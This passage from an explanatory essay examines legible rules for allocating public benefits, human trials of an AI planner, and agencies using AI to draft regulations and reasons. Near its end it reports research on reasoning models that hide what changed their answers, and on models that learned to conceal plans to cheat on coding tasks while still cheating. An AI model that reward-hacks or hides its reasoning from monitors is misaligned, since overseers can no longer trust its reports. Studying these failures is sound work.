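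The fourth rule illustrates a second theorem, that leaving out a relevant fact can create an incentive to discriminate. Among people with a certificate, those from well-funded districts would gain 8 on average, and those from poorly funded districts would gain 6 because fewer of them would pass the test. A city that ignored the test and cared only about the average benefit would have a reason to prefer applicants from well-funded districts. Using the test would remove that reason, because two people with the same results benefit equally wherever they live.

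In their proofs, Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that group membership makes no difference to someone's value once all the other facts are known, and that the advantaged group's share rises steadily as the value rises. They also assume that the authority knows the true values and that the facts it ignores make at least some difference to them. They define simplicity as putting different people in the same cell, which covers small trees and short lists of facts but not every way of making a rule understandable.

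The most important limitation is that the better rule may have to use group membership. The city could probably favour poorly funded districts openly, but in many places it could not lawfully favour a racial group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that admissions systems often take account of geographic or educational disadvantage, and that lawmakers who ban a variable should know what losses the ban causes. Still, if the city only added the test, the share from poorly funded districts would fall from 33% to 20%. Replacing a simple rule with a more accurate one that ignores group membership can therefore make the outcome less equal.

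The theorem also doesn't give the size of the improvement. In the bail data, 62 more facts hardly improved the predictions, so a more complex rule might add little there. In practice, the authority has to estimate people's values from limited data, which can make a complex rule less accurate than a simple one. The theorem also leaves out the benefit of letting people inspect the rule and object to it.

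Complex allocations also make some people worse off. *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes* (Kube et al., 2023) found that using predictions for each household to assign homeless services could reduce the number of households that return to the system, but that a significant fraction of households would get a service that made their own return more likely. Whichever rule an authority prefers, it should calculate each group's gain or loss against both the benchmark and the existing rule. If one group bears most of the loss, the authority can search again with a limit on that group's loss, much as Azizi and colleagues did with their fairness constraints.

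### How the losses compare

The last column of the table gives the loss against a rule with no limit on complexity, where the study's results show it.

| Task | Simple rule | Main result | Loss from simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals (Ault and colleagues) | Formula with 352 parameters | Up to 19.4% less delay than an actuated controller, or 30% with slow tuning | Small with slow tuning and larger with fast training, but no percentage given |
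| Release before trial (Jung and colleagues) | Points for two facts | Half as many defendants face bail, with 0.3 percentage points more missing court | Close to zero; 5 points of AUC on average in 22 other datasets |
| Kidneys (Farias and colleagues) | Points | 8% larger gain in years of life than an official proposal | Not shown by this comparison |
| Lungs (Papalexopoulos and colleagues) | Points for six attributes | 20% to 40% fewer deaths on the waiting list in simulations | Not shown by this comparison |
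| Housing for homeless youth (Azizi and colleagues) | Points or small trees | Smaller gaps between groups, with similar overall success | Not measured |
| Training in Flanders (Cockx and colleagues) | Tree of depth three or four | Most of a gain of nearly 20% in time employed | About 20% to 30% of the black box's gain |
| Programmes in Switzerland (Mascolo and colleagues) | Shallow tree | No gain over caseworkers unless wage subsidies expand | Not shown by this comparison |

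The loss was smallest for bail, where the decision is yes or no and two facts predict most of what can be predicted. It was larger in Flanders, where there are several programmes to choose from and the best choice depends on combinations of facts. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is consistent with expecting small losses when outcomes are noisy and a cut-off hides small errors. None of these studies covers a tax or a benefit amount, and The AI Economist does not measure the loss for its tax schedules either.

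In several of the studies, other choices mattered at least as much as the limit on complexity. Better point values improved the kidney rule without making it longer, relaxing its fairness constraints had a larger effect, and the Swiss gains depended on the number of subsidised jobs. An authority that has never tuned its existing simple rule to data on outcomes should probably do so before considering a black box.

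The figures may also make simple rules look better than they are. Researchers who propose a method for making simple rules have a reason to test it where they expect it to work, and they usually choose the facts or the formula with the task in mind. All the results come from simulations or past records, in which people do not adapt to the new rule. If a city published the Flemish tree, for example, some jobseekers might understate their Dutch skills to get on a course they wanted.

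As of December 2026, no authority is known to have distilled a binding public rule from a learned policy. The lung score comes closest, since machine learning and optimisation informed its weights and it binds hospitals across the United States. But its designers chose a points system first and then searched for good weights within it, so there was no learned policy to distil.

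## Testing the rule on the people it will bind

A simulation can overestimate or underestimate the performance lost by making a rule legible, because people respond to a rule as they understand it. Suppose a simulation puts the gain over the existing rule at 100 for a black box and 80 for a legible rule, a loss of 20. If people misread the black box's incentives and it gains only 70 in practice, while the legible rule still gains 80, the legible rule is better. If people instead learn to game the legible rule and it gains only 50, while the black box still gains 100, the loss is 50. An authority has to try the rules on people to find out which error it is making.

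### A shared pool and an AI planner

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested on human players a learned policy and an explainable rule based on it. Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, a planner offers the players units from the pool, and each player decides how many to keep and returns the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool holds at most 200 and cannot recover once empty.

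In a sample round from the study's 2024 preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the planner offers each player 50 units. Two players return nothing and the other two return 14 and 28, so the pool falls to 42 × 1.4 = 58.8. The group can sustain the pool indefinitely if everyone keeps 29% of each offer, but a player who keeps more may earn more than the others.

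The researchers first wrote simple rules of the form

offer to a player = w × (R ÷ 4) + (1 − w) × R × s,

where R is the number of units in the pool and s is the player's share of everything the group returned in the last round. With w at 1, everyone gets the same offer, so players can live off what others return. With w at 0, offers are proportional to returns, and a player who once returns nothing never gets another offer.

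Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games between people and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train the planner, another neural network, in games with these simulated players. Its reward was the surplus, the total the four players kept over 40 rounds. The researchers then recruited 640 new people in groups of four, and 40 groups played under each of four rules. The inequality score in the table is 0 if all four players earn the same and rises as their earnings diverge.

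| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still active | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offers (w = 1) | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional offers (w = 0) | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Inequality was low under the first two rules mainly because most games collapsed and nobody earned much. The planner's groups earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the other three.

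The planner had learned to redistribute. It made nearly equal offers when the pool was full, but when the pool was low it favoured players who returned more. It usually offered nothing for one to five rounds to players who had returned nothing, then made them a generous offer to draw them back in.

The researchers could describe this behaviour in general terms, but the network's policy remained hard to explain. They therefore wrote a rule with the same main feature, by making w depend on how full the pool was:

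w = (R ÷ 200)²².

With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone gets the same offer. w falls to 0.32 with 190 units in the pool, 0.10 with 180 and almost zero with 150. Suppose one player made a third of the last round's returns, another made two thirds, and the other two returned nothing. With 190 units in the pool, the two who returned nothing would get about 15 each, the player who made a third of the returns would get 58, and the one who made two thirds would get 101. With 150 units, the two who returned nothing would get almost nothing.

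The idea for this rule came from studying the planner, but the researchers chose the exponent by trying many values and keeping the one that produced the largest surplus with the imitated players. Lower exponents brought players back while the pool was still small, so they were offered too little to contribute properly.

In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, the planner and the explainable rule both produced a larger surplus than the proportional rule, and the two did not differ significantly. Earnings were more equal under the explainable rule. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on 990 games and compared it with the explainable rule in 160 new groups. The retrained planner's surplus was slightly larger, but earnings were again more equal under the explainable rule. An authority that cared about equality as well as the surplus might see no loss in using the explainable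 rule.

Players also preferred the explainable rule. They rated the rule they had played under on a five-point scale. On average, they found the explainable rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (2022), players voted instead, and a majority chose an AI system's way of sharing out the returns from an investment game over a human-designed one. The researchers had trained that system to win votes, whereas the planner in the newer study maximised only the surplus.

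The ratings do not show that players preferred the rule itself, because the two sets of players also read different explanations. Players under the explainable rule read that the planner would tend to give to everyone when the pool was large and favour those who returned the most when it was small. Those under the learned planner read only that it aimed to make as much money as possible for all players. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed more groups that played under the explainable rule but read only its goal.

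The explanation also left out the formula. A player who thought 150 units was a large pool would have expected a nearly equal offer but received a nearly proportional one. Players rated the rule as easy to understand, but the study did not test whether they could predict an offer.

People also need time to adjust to a rule. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, under either the retrained planner or the proportional rule. From the first game to the third, the surplus grew under the planner and shrank under the proportional rule, even though the researchers had told players under that rule about the 29% limit. *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) similarly found that most people struggle to learn to act sustainably, even with partners willing to cooperate. The fourth experiment did not include the explainable rule,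 so it is unclear whether that rule would have matched the planner as players gained experience.

A short test can also make a rule look better than it is. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave players a default amount to take from a common pool. Players with a low default took less at first, but they ended up taking about as much as players who had no default.

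In Koster and colleagues' study, simulated players trained to imitate people predicted the human results closely, even for the explainable rule, which was not in their training data. The AI Economist's simulated workers, which had learned to maximise their own reward instead, predicted human players' behaviour less well. This suggests that an authority should train its simulated people on records of real behaviour where it can. But a game with one decision per round is much easier to imitate than a working life under a tax system, and all the human players in Koster and colleagues' experiments came from the UK and the United States.

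### Complicated rules and weaker responses

A rule that works through incentives has an effect only if people notice the incentives. In *Complex Tax Incentives*, Abeler and Jäger (2015) paid people for each unit of work and taxed their earnings under either a simple or a complex system. Both systems gave people the same financial incentives to work. They then added the same series of new taxes to both systems. People under the complex system changed their effort less, and some ignored the new taxes entirely. People with lower cognitive ability underreacted more.

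In the 2013 version of the study, Abeler and Jäger report no evidence that people pay more attention to large changes than to small ones, even though large changes cost more to overlook. Many people under the complex system repeated their previous choice, and they were no less likely to do so when the change was large. An authority therefore cannot assume that people will work out a complicated rule once enough money is at stake.

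A simulation in which everyone responds to the true tax rates will exaggerate what a complicated tax system can achieve, and so overstate the loss from choosing a simple one. In the experiment, both groups faced the same new taxes, and only the system around those taxes differed. Even a one-line benefit rule could therefore get a weak response if an authority adds it to a complicated benefits system. The authority should test the rule together with the other rules that apply to the same people.

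People also systematically misread tax schedules. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020), in *Measuring “Schmeduling”*, asked people to forecast taxes under the US federal income tax schedule and rewarded accurate answers. They estimate that 43% of people use a shortcut called ironing, which means applying their own average tax rate to every income.

Suppose a country taxes income at 10% up to €20,000 and at 40% above that. Someone who earns €30,000 pays €6,000, or 20% on average. If they iron, meaning they apply their average rate to other incomes, they will expect to pay €200 on an extra €1,000 of earnings, when they would actually pay €400. They will also think that someone who earns €50,000 pays €10,000, when that person actually pays €14,000. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky also looked for spotlighting, in which people apply the rate on their last euro to other incomes, and found no evidence of it.

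Ironing is a particular problem for schedules like the AI Economist's, whose rates rise and fall irregularly with income. A search may fine-tune the rate in one bracket to influence how much people work, but taxpayers who iron will not respond to it as intended. The authority can estimate how much this matters by making 43% of its simulated taxpayers respond to their average rate, then searching again for the best unrestricted schedule and the best simple one. The 43% comes from one country's schedule, so the authority should measure its own figure if it can.

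Misunderstanding can sometimes raise a rule's score. Where tax rates rise with income, people who "iron", or assume their average tax rate applies to extra earnings, underestimate the tax on those earnings. They may therefore work more than they would if they understood the schedule. A complicated schedule could do better than the simulation predicts because people misunderstand it, but an authority would have trouble defending that advantage in a statement of reasons.

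### Clear rules and gaming

Once people understand a rule, they can also change their behaviour, or what they report, to get a better result. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites two examples from public programmes. After local officials in Colombia learned how a programme determined eligibility, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. There were anecdotes of people hiding assets, and even borrowing and lending children. In Indonesia, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer.

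Adding more conditions is not a reliable defence. Björkegren and colleagues also cite Niehaus and others, who found that when corrupt officials hand out benefits, using more indicators of poverty can make the targeting worse, because outsiders find it harder to check who is eligible.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), the same researchers describe a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Kenyan lenders use data on people's phone use to decide how much to lend them. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people each week. In some weeks the payment did not depend on what people did, and in others it depended on a single behaviour. For example, the app might pay 12 shillings for each incoming call. In the last phase, it offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that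 of, for example, a high earner.

The weeks with a single reward showed how easily people could change each behaviour. In the researchers' model, changing a behaviour by an amount Δ costs a person ½cΔ², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If the rule pays β per unit, the person gains βΔ − ½cΔ², which is largest when

Δ = β ÷ c.

In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues estimate c at 0.035 cents for sending texts and 0.48 cents for making calls. A typical person would therefore send about 29 more texts a week if rewarded one cent per text, but make only about two more calls a week if rewarded one cent per call.

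Complex behaviours, such as variation in the length of someone's calls, were harder to change than simple ones, such as the average length. This is awkward for legible rules, because the facts people can most easily read and check may also be the easiest to manipulate.

A standard method chooses the weights that best fit people's past behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues instead choose the weights that will fit best after people have responded to them. For a rule with one behaviour, the method minimises the average of

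[y − α − β × (x + β ÷ c)]²,

where y is the right payment for a person, α is a fixed amount and x is what the person would do without incentives. If everyone could game the rule equally well, they would all shift by the same amount, and the method could correct for this by changing α. But some people are much better at gaming than others, so the same phone use could come from a high earner or from someone who games well. The method therefore tends to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change.

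For income, the standard rule deducted about half a shilling for each text a person sent. The robust rule deducted only about a tenth of a shilling, with a similar deduction for texts in the evening. The reward for making a call fell much less, from 0.66 to 0.53 shillings, because calls are harder to fake.

The researchers also used a simulation to show how badly a standard rule can fail. They chose a case in which the most informative behaviour was also the easiest to change, and in which half the people could game the rule ten times as easily as the other half.

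| Rule | Average squared error on the training data | Average squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Standard, refitted once to people's new behaviour | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Standard, refitted twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Refitting the rule every year might not solve the problem. In this simulation, each new rule seemed accurate until people responded to it, and refitting kept switching between two kinds of bad rule, even after 1,000 attempts.

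In the field experiment, some people saw only the app's goal, while others also saw the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders. Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of the robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 percentage points). In the 2020 version of the study, the reduction for the robust rules was about 8%.

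These figures measure the performance lost by disclosing a rule, which adds to the performance lost by making it simple. The rules were short even when they were secret, so the experiment did not compare a published short rule with a secret black box. An authority that has to publish its rule cannot avoid the loss from disclosure, so it should measure how well the simple rule performs after people have seen it.

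It should also allow for the possibility that people can game a black box. Björkegren and colleagues quote a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, worked out its algorithms, and then took $30,000 in one day.

An authority may be able to measure gaming with a survey instead of a field experiment. In the 2026 appendix, the researchers also estimated the costs of changing each behaviour from people's answers to hypothetical questions. Their model predicted that disclosing the standard rule for income would raise its typical error from $3.57 to $3.88. With disclosure, a robust rule based on the survey would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 for one based on the experiment. The survey therefore provided about four fifths of the experiment's predicted benefit. For a rule that estimated intelligence, disclosure hardly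 raised the predicted error, so neither robust version could help much.

Sometimes an authority wants its rule to change people's behaviour. An exam that leads students to learn more has worked, even if they studied only to pass it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti, 2025) examines how a decision-maker that expects gaming can guide people towards real improvement. The method from the Kenyan experiment does not cover such cases, because it assumes that a change in behaviour leaves the right payment unchanged. An authority should therefore first decide which of the facts its rule uses it wants people to change. If a city taxed well-insulated homes less, for example, it would want owners to add insulation but not to forge certificates.

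### A comprehension test

An authority can find out cheaply whether people understand a rule before it tries the rule in the field. Take the housing benefit that starts at €400 a month, falls by 40 cents for each euro of monthly income and stops at zero. A test could have three parts:

1. Ask people to apply the rule to their own case. A tenant with an income of €600 should answer €160.
2. Ask them to predict the effect of a change. If this tenant earned €100 more, the benefit would fall by €40. A tenant with an income of €950 would lose only €20, because the benefit would reach zero. Questions like the second one show whether people have understood the whole rule or only the taper.
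3. Ask them to spot a wrong result. The authority can show people several decision letters, some of which contain mistakes. A letter that awards €240 to the tenant with €600 is wrong because someone calculated 40% of the income but forgot to subtract it from €400.

For the third part, the authority can take the share of wrong letters that people challenge and subtract the share of correct letters that they challenge. Someone who challenges every letter then scores zero.

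People can do well on the first two parts and still fail to notice mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 people. The models people saw made the same predictions but differed in how many facts they appeared to use and whether people could see how they worked. People shown a clear model with few facts were better at working out what it would predict, but no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped them. People who could see inside the model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

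Those were mistakes in the model's own predictions, whereas the wrong letter misapplies a sound rule. A person who can do the sum can catch a misapplied rule, so legibility should help more with letters than it did in these experiments. To test whether people also catch mistakes in the rule itself, the authority could write cases that the rule handles badly, such as a tenant whose income was unusually high for a single month. Everyone would see the result, but only a random half would also see the full rule. The authority would then compare how many people in each half object.

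The experiments also weaken one argument for legible rules. Strandburg expects people to read a rule and foresee where it will go wrong, but in the experiments, seeing the model made people worse at finding its mistakes. An authority should therefore not rely on claimants to discover the rule's faults from their own letters. The result may not apply to a disability group commenting on a draft rule, because the experiments tested individuals using a model's predictions, and a group can spend weeks looking for cases that come out badly.

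The wording of the rule affects the results too. In focus groups for the Kenyan experiment, people had trouble with decimals and complicated calculations, so the researchers rounded the weights. For example, they offered 3 shillings for every 10 texts instead of 0.3 shillings per text. They also randomised the order in which people saw the parts of a rule, in case the first part got more attention. If people fail a comprehension test, the authority should try other wordings before it concludes that the rule is too complicated.

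About 400 people are enough to estimate the share of correct answers to within five percentage points. To compare two rules, the authority should assign people to them at random, with about 300 people per rule to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% correct. It should pay for correct answers, as Rees-Jones and Taubinsky did. It should also test the existing rule, which people may understand even less well than the new one.

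The sample should include enough people who struggle with numbers or the language to report their results separately. Abeler and Jäger's results suggest that these groups would respond least to a complicated rule, and an average score could hide this. Officials who will apply the rule by hand should also take the test, since they may make mistakes like those of the players who followed Skirzyński and colleagues' flowcharts.

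### Recalculating the loss

The authority can now replace the assumed responses in its simulator with the ones it has measured. For the housing benefit, the comprehension test might show that a third of tenants expect to lose the whole benefit if they earn more, and a survey might show how easily tenants could hide income. The authority then has to search for the best rule again, because the measured responses may change which rule is best. It should score the legible rule, the black box and the existing rule using how people would respond to each one, given what they would know about it in practice.

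A trial in a few places can reveal responses that nobody anticipated. The authority would introduce the legible rule in some randomly chosen towns, keep the existing rule in the others and compare how well the two rules meet the objective. It should measure the results more than once, since Koster and colleagues found that behaviour was still changing in the third game.

The authority also needs enough towns. Koster and colleagues counted each group of four players as one observation because the players in a group affected each other. Residents of a town also affect each other, for example by competing for the same homes or telling each other how to qualify. A trial in ten towns therefore provides ten observations, however many people live in them.

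The authority may be unable to include the black box in such a trial, because it could not lawfully apply an unpublished rule to the public. It can still have some paid volunteers play under the black box, as Koster and colleagues did with their planner, and others under the legible rule.

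## Writing the reasons and explaining the rule to the public

After an authority chooses a rule and measures how people respond to it, it has to tell the public why it adopted the rule. American courts expect its stated reasons to connect the evidence to the choice, while EU institutions can usually give a briefer explanation.

Writing the statement is harder when an AI system proposed the rule. The system can produce pages of plausible reasons in seconds, but those reasons may have nothing to do with why it proposed the rule.

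### What the statement should contain

The statement should begin with the objective and who set it. In the heating-grant example, the city chose to count each euro equally regardless of who receives it, and a different weighting could have led to a different rule. If the city called its rule "optimal" without mentioning this choice, it would present a political decision as a calculation.

The authority should then use the same objective and data to compare the alternatives, including the existing rule, the best rule found with no limit on complexity, and any simple rule that performed almost as well. It should state as a number how much performance it is giving up for simplicity, and say what the public gets in return.

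Each condition needs its own evidence, because a high score for the whole rule does not show that every condition contributes to it. For each one, the authority can report how much the score falls when the condition is removed, and how wrong the data could be before the condition was no longer worth including. It should also give any independent reason to expect the relationship behind the condition to hold.

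The authority should also admit the errors it knows about and tell the people affected what they can do. An American agency can lose in court for ignoring an important problem, so acknowledging an error and explaining why the rule is still worth having is usually safer than staying silent, though the agency's lawyers may worry that this helps challengers.

The last part of the statement describes how the authority used AI. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher lists questions that the advocacy group Governing for Impact put to the US Office of Personnel Management about a proposed rule. The group asked which AI product the agency had used, how it had chosen and bought the product, and what data the developer had trained it on. It also requested the prompts (the instructions given to the model) and the outputs, and asked how staff had checked and used the outputs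 and whether outsiders had been involved. Ascher accepts that the Administrative Procedure Act may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI. But if a public comment makes legal arguments for disclosure, the agency probably has to answer them.

Ascher and Lewis note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that, under older cases about computer models, courts already require agencies to explain a model's assumptions and methods and to defend any part that someone challenges. They infer that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results, and why it considers them reliable.

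Suppose the city also tries a black box that uses 40 facts about each household. The original example used averages for four kinds of household, so a model with more facts can do better. After paying €5 for each inspection, the black box is worth €3,700 per 100 households, compared with €3,550 for the rule that covers low-income households and poorly insulated homes. The city adopts the simpler rule and writes:

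> From 1 January, the city will give a heating grant to every household that has a low income or a poorly insulated home. The council set the objective of maximising the total benefit of the grants minus their cost, counting each euro equally whoever receives it. An AI system compared all rules with up to three conditions from a list the council had approved. City staff then checked the scores on households the system had not used. For every 100 households, this rule is worth €3,550 after inspection costs, while giving everyone a grant, as we do now, is worth €1,800. A computer model that uses 40 facts about each household would be worth €3,700. We accept the loss of €150, or 4%, so that residents can check their own entitlement. Low-income households in well-insulated homes gain only €10 each on average, but covering all low-income households saves 50 inspections. Other households in poorly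 insulated homes gain about €150 each. That estimate relies on figures from installers and may be too high. We will check it against heating bills next winter and remove the insulation condition if the true gain is below €25. The rule will refuse some households that would benefit from a grant, including some with a seriously ill member. They can ask an official to review the decision.

The €25 threshold is the point at which the gains of the ten households that qualify only through poor insulation would equal the cost of the 50 inspections needed to find them. An annex would define "low income" and "poorly insulated", and describe the AI system, the data and the tests. Most residents will read only the first sentence, so the city should print that sentence on the application form with a few worked examples.

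### AI drafting in American agencies

American agencies have begun to use AI to write reasons as well as rules. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) recounts that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. That summer, DOGE presented a tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

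HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) is a set of instructions and slides made public through a freedom of information request. SweetREX goes through an agency's regulations section by section, assesses whether a statute requires each one, and recommends what to delete. Officials review the results in a spreadsheet, with deletion as the default. They are asked to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool would delete, but only one to justify deleting a section that it would keep.

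SweetREX then drafts a proposed rule, including the preamble, which gives the reasons. After the public comments, it groups the comments by argument, lawyers select the arguments to include, and the tool drafts the final rule. The slides assured staff that agency teams would make all the decisions and that the tool's "evidence-backed flags protect you in court".

A flag can't protect an agency unless someone has checked the reasoning behind it. Some of SweetREX's criteria also require value judgements, such as whether a regulation's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits. A language model will produce an answer, but the agency still has to defend how much weight each consideration gets.

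It is unclear how much influence SweetREX had. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a person familiar with the documents who could not tell, from the documents or the Federal Register, whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations. According to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, DOGE used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations, and reportedly to write all of the deregulatory rules at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

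The Department of Transportation planned to go further and draft new rules with its version of Google's Gemini model. ProPublica obtained notes of a meeting in January 2026 at which the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough." He said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter had Gemini write a notice of proposed rulemaking on a topic from the audience. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text of the rule, so the model had apparently written reasons for a rule that did not exist. Another recalled the presenter calling most of the text in preambles "word salad". According to a staff member briefed on the matter, the department had by then used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

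Other uses are narrower. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Records obtained by the legal group Democracy Forward confirm that the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to repeal guidance documents. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy has been more open than most and published the prompts it uses to analyse federal texts, as its *From the Desk of the Chief Counsel* (2025) describes.

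In August 2026, former federal officials warned in the Bloomberg report that courts may overturn rules linked to AI, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and usually cannot explain how an AI system reached its conclusion. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* supports using AI to find outdated regulations, but also says a court could strike down a rule that contains errors, even if they are minor and easy to correct.

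### A ruling on ChatGPT's reasons

The closest ruling so far concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, which cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in April 2025. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes how two DOGE staff members had given ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. Its whole analysis for an academic study of the plastics industry was "#DEI".

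In May 2026, a federal trial judge in New York ruled for the grant recipients in McMahon (2026), *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. The government had argued that ChatGPT's answers did not taint the final decisions. Ascher reports that the court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The court found that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection.

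The court decided these points under the Constitution, in a case that did not involve a regulation. A court reviewing a regulation under the Administrative Procedure Act would apply different tests. But the reasoning about responsibility would easily extend to regulations, so an agency that copies a model's reasons into a preamble will probably have to defend them as its own.

### What challengers can find out

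The grant recipients won partly because they had the prompts, but people who challenge a regulation may not even know that an agency used AI. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, and AI-generated text can go undetected, according to law professor Bridget Dooling's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials did their jobs properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Dooling argues that this was tolerable while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their rules, and that AI completely undermines that assumption.

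Whether evidence exists depends on what the agency keeps. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on 21 August, advises agencies that using AI does not by itself create a federal record. Prompts are likely to be records if staff save them in an agency system and either share them with colleagues or use them for official purposes beyond personal convenience. Outputs are likely to be records if staff save them and use them for official business. Search results that nobody acts on are probably not records, nor are some uncirculated rough notes and early drafts. An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists.

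Suppose an official asks a model for ten justifications of a rule, copies the best one into the preamble and discards the rest. Under the guidance, the nine rejected answers may not count as records, and the agency might be free to destroy the tenth once the preamble is finished. Yet a court would learn a lot from seeing that the agency picked its stated reason from ten candidates. The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, so an agency may have to keep more under other laws, for instance once someone sues. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create such records effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

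Even when records exist, the public may not see all of them. SweetREX's slides mention more than 8,000 words of instructions to the model, but the released copy marks that part as subject to Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations, among other things.

An authority that wants to be believed should keep more than this minimum. For the heating grants, the city should save the data, the objective as the software calculated it, the list of permitted conditions, every candidate's score, all the prompts and a record of who made each choice. An outside expert could then rerun the search and check whether it produces the same rule.

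### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

American courts already have a doctrine, known as pretext, for agencies that give false reasons. The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that the Secretary had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found that the evidence before the Secretary could have supported the decision, but still sent the decision back because the voting rights explanation appeared contrived.

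Such challenges rarely succeed, because a court needs strong evidence of bad faith before it will look into officials' motives. An agency may also have unstated reasons alongside a genuine one, but in the census case, the stated reason seemed to have played no real part in the decision.

An agency that uses AI can give a false reason without knowing it, because a model's explanation of its proposal may not describe what produced the proposal. The Regulatory Review's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence* compares this to pretext, since in both cases the stated and actual reasons may differ. The doctrine is an awkward fit, though, because the Secretary's staff knew what had happened and their emails revealed it, while there may be no one who can reliably explain why a language model made its proposal.

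Experiments show that a language model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

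Those models are now old, but training can still make a model's written reasoning less complete. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks, the model learned to hide its plans and kept cheating. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a similar effect in a training run where engineers had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

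An agency could do something similar without training a model. If its lawyers keep sending back drafts whose reasons sound weak, they will end up with strong-sounding reasons for the same rule. These experiments show that a model's own account is poor evidence of why it proposed something. None of them involved drafting regulations, so they don't show how often a model's reasons for a rule would be wrong.

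The problem is smaller when an ordinary search program finds the rule. The program proposed the heating rule because it scored highest on a known objective and dataset, and anyone with the files can confirm this. But the city needs evidence about homes to explain why insulation predicts a large benefit. The city should therefore keep its account of how it found the rule separate from its reasons for adopting it, and shouldn't ask a language model to merge the two.

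### Does the origin of a rule matter?

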